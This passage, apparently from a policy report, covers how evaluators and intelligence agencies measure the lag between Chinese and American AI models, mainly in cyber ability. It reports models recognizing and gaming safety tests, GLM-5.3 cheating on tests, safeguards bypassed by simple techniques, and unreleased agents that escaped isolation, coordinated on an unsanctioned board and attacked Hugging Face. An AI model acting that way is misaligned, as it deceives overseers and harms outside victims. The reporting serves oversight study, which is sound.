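V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by less than 8 points on six of the nine benchmarks and by 33 to 39 points on the other three: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weights its five fields equally, which gives those three benchmarks about half the combined weight of the nine, so they account for most of the eight-month lag.

CAISI found GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. The model scored 42% on PortBench, well below the 60% that CAISI had recorded for the older Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

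The apparent fall in the lag from eight months to six is less certain than either figure. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and add ExploitBench. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored 7 points higher than V4 Pro on one and within about 2 points of it on the rest. Part of the apparent fall may come from the change of benchmarks.

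UK AISI and CAISI jointly ran the fifth evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model as an online service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23. The institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and CAISI had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

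That benchmark was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's earlier report had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so scores for the same model can differ by a few points between reports. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code it chooses on the target. The most cyber-capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

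The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished in six and seven. The simulated network has no active defenders, so finishing the attack shows only that a model could break into a small, weakly protected system.

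### The narrowing lag in cybersecurity

UK AISI has tracked models' cyber ability since 2023. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it estimates that recent open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in internal tests of models released between January and September 2025.

The lower end of the new range comes from 70 short tasks in four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. The upper end comes from the simulated network "The Last Ones", where GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

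UK AISI also warned that the narrower gap did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. Partial evidence came in August, when Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu had announced its next model, GLM-5.3, and would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws.

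CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests, which found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

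In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited these findings in a joint report. They concluded that it was no longer safe to assume Chinese models were six months behind in cybersecurity. On timing alone, their conclusion is reasonable, since Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Both models can build complete exploits, but they are not necessarily equally good at it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index of cyber ability to place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August 2026, that means January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. The independent index deserves more weight on the size of the gap, because Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had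 restricted its own model on the grounds that such abilities would spread.

Other testers agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for an open-weight model. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

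### From release to report

In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) recommended that the US Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. CAISI has never published an assessment nearly that quickly.

| Model | Release | CAISI's report | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | September 30, 2025 | about 8 months |
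| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 days at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | finished July 8, published July 17 | 22 days, then 9 more |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 days |
| GLM-5.3 | announced August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 days |

Testing takes up only part of this time. CNAS complained in June 2026 that all three assessments published by then had come out weeks or months after the technical work was complete. CAISI (2026) published the next one, on GLM-5.2, nine days after finishing it. Private firms can be faster. Graphistry and Semgrep had evaluated GLM-5.2's security skills by June 25, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). That was nine days after the model's release and 22 days before CAISI's report.

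Three days would probably be enough for a rough cyber score, but not for an evaluation like the one of GLM-5.2, which also covered mathematics, science, software, jailbreaks and agent hijacking. Even the seven-day report on Kimi K3 included only a few tests and had a wide margin of error. A short notice within 72 hours and a full report a few weeks later would be more realistic.

Fast testing matters most before the weights come out. As UK AISI points out, nobody can recall an open-weight model, and anyone with a copy can strip out its safeguards. The Kimi K3 report came out four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights, which gave defenders a little time. CAISI's report on GLM-5.3 came about 20 days after that model's weights were due.

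### The dispute over eight months

The eight-month lag suggests a comfortable American lead. One reason to doubt the figure is that nobody outside CAISI can run PortBench. In May 2026 CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of the benchmark, but a description would not let others check the scores. Publishing the tasks would, but developers could then train on them. A better defense of the figure is that the lag also appears on tests CAISI does not keep private. V4 Pro's largest deficit was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on public hacking challenges.

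Private tests do not always favor American models. The blog post *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* (2026) describes a private test in which Zhipu's GLM-5.1 beat Claude Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting flaws in real systems, including a flaw that allowed account takeovers at a large American bank. CAISI later found that GLM-5.1's successor was only about level with Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because they can't rerun the blog's test either.

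The choice of benchmarks makes the largest difference to the estimated lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, it matched American models released 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index. On WebDev Arena, which ranks models by the web pages they create, Kimi K3 came first, ahead of Claude Fable 5.

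These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 argues that the index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Arena is relevant to a company choosing a model to build websites, but a government worried about hacking should care more about the joint cyber evaluation, in which Kimi K3 was far behind. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks included none on cybersecurity.

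Token limits could also have made some models look weaker than they are. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 tends to need more tokens than American models to reach an answer, so a tight limit applied to every model would lower its score more than theirs. UK AISI says its own tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly, because it did not try to tune its setup for them.

There is some direct evidence that this effect is small in cybersecurity. When UK AISI raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 of its tasks instead of 70, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models as before.

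However, the same number of tokens can cost much more with one model than with another. At list prices, one full-length attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Extra attempts help a great deal if a model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step. A model that finishes one attack in ten, as Kimi K3 did, has a 90% chance of at least one success in 22 independent attempts.

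CAISI's main defense against the charge of picking convenient tests is that it committed to its test suite before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores, and reported that V4 Pro nearly matched the best American models in mathematics and science. But the suite could already have favored tests on which Chinese models were known to be weak, and CAISI changed the suite before its next report.

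Political interest in the results makes outside checks more important. When CAISI published its first evaluation, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report made clear "that American AI dominates". The scores may be sound, but readers in other countries have reason to want a second source.

The other estimates of the lag on broad tests and in cybersecurity mostly fall between four and seven months. Most of them concern newer models, but UK AISI also tested V4 Pro and found it five months behind on short cyber tasks and at least seven months behind on "The Last Ones". Eight months is therefore a reasonable estimate of V4 Pro's overall lag in April 2026, but a poor one for Chinese AI in general. For work such as web development, the lag may be close to zero.

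The gap in ability can also grow while the lag shrinks. If a model is eight months behind and METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, the leader's horizon is 2^(8/7) ≈ 2.2 times as long. If the lag falls to five months but the horizon doubles every four, the ratio rises to 2^(5/4) ≈ 2.4. CNAS argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, not by how far behind they are. This is better for warning, because a model that can break into a power company is dangerous whether or not a better one exists.

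Governments also need to know when others will match today's best models. The usual estimate of the gap instead measures how long ago the best models were at the follower's current level. In July 2026, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's overall level in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model. Followers can match a single dangerous skill sooner, as GLM-5.3 shows.

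### Models and behavior that the tests miss

This testing depends on developers continuing to release their models for download. An institute can test a closed model only through an online service, which can restrict the choice of tests considerably, as the Kimi K3 evaluation shows. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American and British testers could lose access to the Chinese models that are most important to test.

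Institutes cannot test a model that an uncooperative developer has not released. If Zhipu or DeepSeek made a sudden advance and used it only internally, CAISI's charts would show no change and would overstate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. Going by CAISI's record in 2026, a report would follow one to five weeks after the model's release. Unreleased American models make the lag look smaller than it is. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July 2026. If so, Kimi K3 was further behind than any comparison of released models could show.

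Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, placed models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu in fictional scenarios. Within a few months, the rate at which these models recognized the test rose from almost zero to near that of American models. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is, and one that holds back its skills will look less capable than it is. An institute cannot rule out these errors by reproducing the developer's scores, because the model may have recognized the developer's tests too.

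Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model sometimes cheated in Irregular's tests. Testers who run a model themselves can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that Neo Research's scenario was probably fictional. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

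## What papers, hiring records, leaks and insiders reveal

Before a model is released, outsiders have to learn about it from documents, such as research papers, job advertisements and leaked memos, or from people who have seen the work. Most of these documents take a long time to reach outsiders. Leaks and insiders provide information sooner, but it is harder to check.

### How observatories turn documents into indicators

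The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, offers free online tools for tracking research, patents, investment and the technology workforce. Its *Documentation* describes the database of more than 280 million scholarly articles that its research tools use. Each week, software collects new records from several outside sources, merges duplicates and labels each article by subject. To find articles about large language models, for instance, the software uses one such model to summarize each article's title and abstract in a sentence and then decide whether the summary fits the subject.

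The labels are approximate, so a change in the labeling software can be mistaken for a change in the field. When researchers independently judged whether 256 articles were about AI safety, they agreed on only 75%.

The software then groups articles that cite one another and use similar language. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Map of Science* contains over 91,000 such clusters, and users can filter them by predicted growth. A cluster has "extreme growth" if its share of the world's papers rises by at least 8% a year over three years, measured from its previous peak. A cluster that peaks this year at 100 of every million papers would need about 126 of every million three years later to qualify. Using shares keeps a general rise in publishing from looking like a breakthrough.

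Analysts can also count patents by subject, job advertisements by the skills they mention, government procurement notices by the equipment requested, and open-weight models by the number of downloads. These counts measure activity around AI, so analysts still have to argue that the counts reflect what the best models can do.

### Delays in the data

The Emerging Technology Observatory last updated its *Research Almanac*, a dashboard of research trends, on August 11, 2026. According to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, the new data cover papers published from 2019 to 2024 and show that annual output on large language models grew by 886% over that period. But the newest papers counted were already 19 months old when the dashboard was updated. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 27-fold in 19 months.

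The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has a similar delay. Its list of notable models comes from Epoch AI as of February 2026, but its paper and patent counts end in 2024. It found about 258,000 AI papers in computer science for that year, up 6.3% on 2023, a slower rise than before. Yet Epoch AI's capability index shows progress speeding up from April 2024, so anyone gauging progress by the number of papers would have seen a slowdown that year instead.

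Gaps in the data can also distort comparisons between countries. In the same report, China's share of 2024 papers is 17.8% and the United States' is 7.3%, but 39% of papers have no known country. The Emerging Technology Observatory has lost access to many journals that are available only in China, so its data may undercount Chinese papers.

### Patents, job advertisements and downloads

Patents are slower still, since offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing. Comparisons between countries also depend heavily on the measure used. Stanford HAI found that China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024, while American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010. Companies can also keep a training method secret instead of patenting it.

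Job advertisements are much more current. The AI Index uses data from Lightcast, which collects postings every day. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* argues that when postings start to mention new AI skills, employers have moved from experimenting to real investment. This may be true of a bank or a hospital adopting AI that is already on sale. An AI developer's advertisements can instead reveal its priorities, such as a new chip team, but they show only an intention to hire, and the company may fill its most sensitive posts without advertising.

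Download counts show what developers around the world are adopting, but they miss the leading closed models, which can't be downloaded. On Hugging Face, text generators rose from 11% of downloads of the most popular models in 2022 to 42% in 2025. Counts of software projects need more care. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but fewer than 4% had ten or more "stars", the site's equivalent of a bookmark. Chinese developers often use other sites, so GitHub counts leave out some of their work.

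### FUSE and the record of forecasts from text

From 2011 to 2017, IARPA, the research funder for American intelligence agencies, ran a program called Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) to get early warning from scientific text. Its teams built software to scan papers and patents in English and Chinese and predict which technologies would become prominent two to five years later.

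*A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), co-written by FUSE's founding manager, describes the program's main difficulty as finding a defensible way to measure success. The program tried comparing the software's rankings with experts' opinions and with later use of technical terms. After consulting likely users, it settled on a minimum standard of 33% precision (the share of flagged terms that become prominent) and 50% recall (the share of prominent terms that the system flagged).

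Suppose 100 terms become prominent. A system that just meets the standard flags 150 terms, of which 50 are right and 100 are false alarms, and it misses the other 50. Weather forecasters combine these numbers in the critical success index:

correct warnings / (correct warnings + false alarms + misses) = 50 / (50 + 100 + 50) = 25%

That may be good enough for an analyst deciding what to read next. It would be a poor basis for an emergency decision.

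One FUSE team, at the defense company BAE Systems, built a system called ARBITER. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, describes more than 200 indicators, including how many inventors used a term and how often patents described the technology as something already in use. The team gave ARBITER patents up to a certain year and checked its forecasts against the use of each term three years later. Past growth was the best predictor of future use.

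ARBITER's other results suggest that a sudden jump would be hard to foresee. Its indicators were much better at predicting whether use of a term would rise than by how much. The strongest had correlations of about 0.5 for the first and about 0.2 for the second. They also worked better three years ahead than one or two. In a forecast from 2007 to 2010, "quantum computing" scored zero because patents had rarely used the term by 2007. A technology still confined to a few laboratories would have had the same problem.

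Klavans and colleagues later tested a simpler method on about 100,000 research communities, using four indicators such as the age of a community's papers. Eight of the ten computing communities ranked highest in 2014 had exceptional growth by 2017, including software-defined networks and the internet of things. But the method met FUSE's standard only when the researchers left out communities with fewer than 20 papers a year, where new ideas are likely to start. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because they set the number of forecasts at one and a half times the number of communities that actually grew, and a real forecaster doesn't know that number in advance.

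*What Is an Emerging Technology? (2015)*, a review of the field, warned that a technology may appear to be emerging only because of the model used to detect it. Klavans and colleagues' own results support this. When they grouped the same literature with a newer method, only three of the ten computing topics on the 2014 list stayed the same.

Their forecast from 2018 is a harder test, because nobody yet knew the answers. Its ten leading AI topics included image captioning, word embedding and generative adversarial networks, which were then the main way to create realistic images. None was labeled as large language models or the transformer, the 2017 design on which those models are based. Some of that work may have been grouped under word embedding, but an analyst could not have learned from the list that large language models would become important.

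The Emerging Technology Observatory first used a similar model with four indicators. According to its *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to have extreme growth.

| Forecasts | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| FUSE's minimum standard | 33% | 50% |
| ARBITER, English patents | 52% | 49% |
| ARBITER, Chinese patents | 61% | 47% |
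| Klavans and colleagues, computing, 2014–2017 | 43% | 65% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory's first model, in use | about 10% | not reported |

These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Up to 9% of all clusters have extreme growth, and if the true share is close to that, picking clusters at random would have worked almost as well as the method behind the last figure.

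The observatory has since switched to a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster. It tested the network on clusters left out of the training data, but those clusters came from the same years as the training data, so the test does not show how well the network will predict a new period. Nobody can score its forecasts for 2026 to 2028 until 2029 at the earliest, and even a perfect score would show only that the network can predict what researchers will publish about.

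### Analysts who read Chinese sources

Analysts who read Chinese can use company announcements, government plans and local news that English-language databases miss. The Emerging Technology Observatory runs Scout, a tool for finding such material, and its editors also publish selections. The September 2026 selection covered two months, so it was far more current than the observatory's paper counts.

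Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, combined Chinese documents with model rankings, patents and investment data. Its *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (May 2025) estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones and catching up. The estimate has held up fairly well for everyday use but was too low for harder tasks, since a year later CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. This is probably because Recorded Future relied largely on Elo scores, which rank models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and Chinese models tend to do better on such rankings than in tests of hacking or long programming tasks.

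Recorded Future also counted papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, from 2021 to 2024. Tsinghua University came first with 643, Huawei sixth with 228 and Tencent seventh with 197. Paper counts are a reasonable guide to where China's researchers are, but they are less useful for predicting which company will build the best model, because the Chinese models CAISI has since chosen to test came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu.

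Official registers might miss models that companies keep for their own staff. China's internet regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by January 2025, but Recorded Future judged that the rules slow only developers who want to offer products to the public.

Strider, another intelligence company, worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, on a report published in June 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the report listed the addresses, operating status, computing capacity and owners of 207 Chinese AI data centers. One, underwater off Hainan, was running assistants based on DeepSeek's models.

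The list may be a good source of leads, but the total is weak evidence of China's ability to train frontier models. In China's main hubs, Cottier and Bye found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Huawei's Horinger campus, which is small by American standards. Most of the 207 must therefore be fairly small too, unless the largest are outside those hubs. Chinese companies and local governments also have reasons to exaggerate planned capacity, so even an accurately translated announcement may overstate it.

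### Silence and staff movements

Counts of papers and model details become misleading when the most important companies stop publishing. Stanford HAI reports that industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size of their leading models. Because the companies likely to have the biggest models are missing from the data, the largest reported models have stayed at around a trillion parameters for three years, which makes it look as if models have stopped growing.

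Industry's share of influential research has fallen too. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024. These figures may overstate the decline, since papers written jointly with universities seem to be counted separately and recent citation counts are still changing.

When scientists stop publishing on a subject, it can sometimes be a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. His inference was sound because the halt was new and limited to one subject on which physicists had recently published a great deal.

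AI companies now keep quiet about so much that silence is weaker evidence of a breakthrough. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has made a major advance in training. If companies with such an advance stay silent 95% of the time, and companies without one 85% of the time, silence raises the chance only to 11%. If companies without an advance were silent just 20% of the time, silence would raise it to about 35%. Observers should therefore look for a change in one company's habits, such as a team that published every few months and then stopped. Even then, the team may have stopped because it changed projects or failed.

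Staff movements have the same ambiguity. When a group of specialists joins one company, the hires can show what the company wants to build, but it may just have offered more money. Departures are harder to interpret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither would show how capable OpenAI's internal models were.

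### Leaks, press reports and anonymous models

Leaks can reach outsiders within days, long before a paper or patent would. They are also among the few ways to learn about an internal model without the developer's agreement. The November 2026 report on unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, drew on more than two dozen sources.

Multiple sources are reassuring only if they learned what they know independently. Ten employees who heard the same presentation are closer to one source than to ten. The report's claim that these models were far more powerful than public ones is also hard to use without a score or a task. Leaks are more valuable when they contain something outsiders can check. Epoch AI, for example, could compare the power figure in the leaked OpenAI memo with estimates of Anthropic's spending.

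Insiders can also be wrong about other companies. The Washington Times reported that OpenAI, before releasing its first reasoning model in 2024, told senior American officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek released R1 about five months later. OpenAI's estimate was accurate, but Katrina Mulligan, who worked on its government relations, said the company had not expected a Chinese lab to be the first to catch up.

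Developers sometimes put unreleased models on public ranking sites under false names to see how users rate them. In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on one such site, Chatbot Arena, and users quickly noticed that it rivaled the best public models. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the company had been testing a version of the model on the site.

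This gave outsiders a rare chance to try an unreleased model without being invited. But developers usually put a model on a ranking site shortly before release, so outsiders get little advance notice. Users can also guess the wrong developer, and the model they try may differ from the one released. In April 2025, Meta promoted a high Arena score for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download.

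### Whistleblowers and the law

An employee who has used an internal model can describe it better than any outside analyst, but speaking up can be expensive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise never to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law had offered him little protection. That June he and 12 other current and former AI company employees published an open letter asking for a "right to warn".

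The letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal. This is a serious problem for monitoring because secretly training a much better model is generally legal. An employee who revealed it could be breaking a confidentiality agreement without exposing a crime.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further by protecting certain employees who report that a frontier developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But Winshell (2025) found in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who is protected. The final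 law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models without such duties may not qualify.

The law also protects employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but it doesn't give the same protection to employees who tell a journalist or Epoch AI. A warning could therefore reach the government but not independent observers. Congress was still considering federal protections in August 2026.

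Whistleblowers can mislead without meaning to. Safety staff see the most worrying results, often from one project, and may not know how a model does on other tasks. People who leave in anger may remember events selectively. Insiders may also stay silent because they fear losing a job or shares, so their silence doesn't show that nothing is wrong.

### What Hugging Face learned from a break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face discovered what unreleased OpenAI models could do when they broke into the company on their own during safety testing, according to Axios. Hugging Face had neither requested nor been offered a chance to evaluate the models, but the attack was direct evidence of their ability because it worked against a real company's defenses.

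The victim of such an attack can examine its own computers, which the developer does not control, but it cannot see failed attempts elsewhere, the instructions the models received or how much computing they used. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, details that would have been hard to learn from the intrusion alone.

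A break-in therefore shows the minimum that internal models can do, but nobody chooses when that evidence arrives. Break-ins are a poor way to track progress, because a company that contains its next model better will produce no such evidence, however capable the model is. A victim may also blame human hackers or a public model, especially if the developer says nothing.

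## What intelligence agencies collect and what they have said in public

Hugging Face learned what OpenAI's unreleased models could do because the models attacked it. Intelligence agencies can seek such information deliberately, by intercepting a company's messages, recruiting its employees as sources and exchanging what they find with allies. How often they do this to AI developers is mostly secret, and American agencies face legal limits on doing it to the American companies that lead the field.

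### Means that other observers lack

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, takes in vast amounts of data every day. According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, this includes intercepted foreign communications and electronic signals from radar and weapons systems. Messages between researchers could reveal a training result months before a release, and an informant inside a company could describe a model that no outsider had used. Intercepted messages and informants are probably the best ways to detect an internal model from outside, because they don't depend on new buildings, new chips or a public release.

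Governments also have classified satellites, but their advantage over private companies has shrunk. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2022) pointed out that companies now sell satellite images and signals intelligence, and sometimes deliver analysis of breaking events before the agencies do. Sharper images would also do little to show what chips are inside a building and what they are doing, which is Epoch AI's hardest problem. Bank and customs records could help more, because they might show who bought the chips and where the chips went.

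The table separates uses against AI developers that are publicly documented from those that outsiders can only infer.

| Means | What it could show | Use against AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | Test results, plans and release dates | Inferred from the NSA's general work |
| Human sources | What an internal model can do and who uses it | Inferred |
| Classified imagery | Construction and activity at a site | Inferred |
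| Financial and customs records | Chip purchases and smuggling routes | Partly documented, through prosecutions for chip smuggling |
| Sharing between allies | Any of the above | Documented for warnings about hacking, inferred for developers' progress |
| Reports from American AI companies | Suspicious accounts and queries | Documented, through the companies' own disclosures |

Some official figures could be based on secret sources without anyone outside the government knowing. For example, the US Commerce Department's estimate that Huawei would make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 might have come from intercepted messages, trade data or an analyst's calculations.

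Agencies still have to analyze the messages they collect. David Imbordino, the NSA's cybersecurity chief, told a conference in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem" and that analysis can take days or weeks. Analysts also need to recognize what matters. William Hannas, a former CIA officer, told The Washington Times (2023) that he had sometimes counted just a handful of people seriously studying Chinese technology. He said he had also seen intelligence reports based almost entirely on open sources, with a classified snippet added to justify budgets. This is one man's experience from before the recent surge of interest in AI, so staffing may have improved. But the political scientist Amy Zegart also argues that agencies need to make it much easier to recruit people who can understand other countries' technology.

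### Foreign and domestic developers

Suppose DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Anthropic in San Francisco each train a much better model and keep it for internal use. The NSA could lawfully target the emails of DeepSeek's staff in China, and the CIA could try to recruit one of them, but neither agency could simply do the same to Anthropic.

Executive Order 12333, the 1981 order that governs American intelligence work, treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "United States person" unless a foreign government directs and controls it. American agencies that collect foreign intelligence may not collect information within the country to learn about such a company's domestic activities. To intercept communications inside the United States for intelligence purposes, the government generally needs an order from a special court under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and to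 get one it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. The FBI can investigate crimes and foreign spying at an AI company, but training a better model is not a crime or foreign spying.

Agencies are still allowed to read what an American company publishes and accept what it chooses to give them. Their knowledge of its internal models may therefore depend on the company's cooperation, and an engineer who uses a model every day could know far more about it than the NSA. Because US laws are designed to direct intelligence collection abroad, the government could learn of a sudden advance in China before one in California.

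Lawfully collected information may still not reach the people who need it. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) notes that, before the September 11, 2001 attacks, legal and cultural barriers kept foreign-intelligence agencies and domestic law enforcement from sharing information in time. A similar problem could arise with AI if the NSA tracked Chinese developers while the FBI and the Commerce Department dealt with American ones.

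*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 5, 2026, that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would take over the White House's AI portfolio, which includes domestic technology and economic policy. The appointment makes one official responsible for both intelligence and AI policy, but doesn't by itself give the agencies any new power to collect information inside the United States.

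### Comparing American technology with that of rivals

Judging whether China is catching up with the United States requires knowledge of both countries. In an opinion article for Fox News in early 2025, Zegart and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, argued that American intelligence agencies had never developed a robust way to compare American technology with other countries' because they had always focused on foreign countries. This mattered less when the government itself invented important technologies, such as GPS. Now most advances come from companies and universities, and the government struggles to follow them. Zegart and Rice added that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were working to improve their ability to make such comparisons.

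MITRE's *Science and Technology Net Assessment and Competitive Strategy* (2023) had already called for regular comparisons of countries' technological capabilities and said that American leaders needed to be much better equipped to make decisions about technology. The military has long made similar "net assessments," which compare both sides' forces instead of describing only the enemy's.

A simple calculation shows what ignorance of one's own side costs. Suppose analysts' estimates are typically off by two months for China's best internal model and by four months for America's. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the gap between them is:

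√(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5 months

Perfect intelligence about China would reduce this only to four months. Halving the error on the American side would reduce it to about 2.8.

The argument is now partly out of date because CAISI compares Chinese and American models. But its comparisons can't include a Chinese internal model, or an American one unless the developer supplies it.

Intelligence agencies can make some useful comparisons from public information alone. In an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2025), Zegart described how a research assistant used AI tools to search the web for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers and found information about 201 of them. More than half had trained only in China, which undermined the common belief that China's best AI researchers train in the United States.

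### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, gave the NSA a formal role in assessing frontier models. Under Section 3, several departments had 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold, after consulting other officials.

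The same section called for a voluntary program in which developers can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to qualify. They can also give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

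Developers can't refuse the label, even though they can decline to hand over a model. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, complaining that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model performed.

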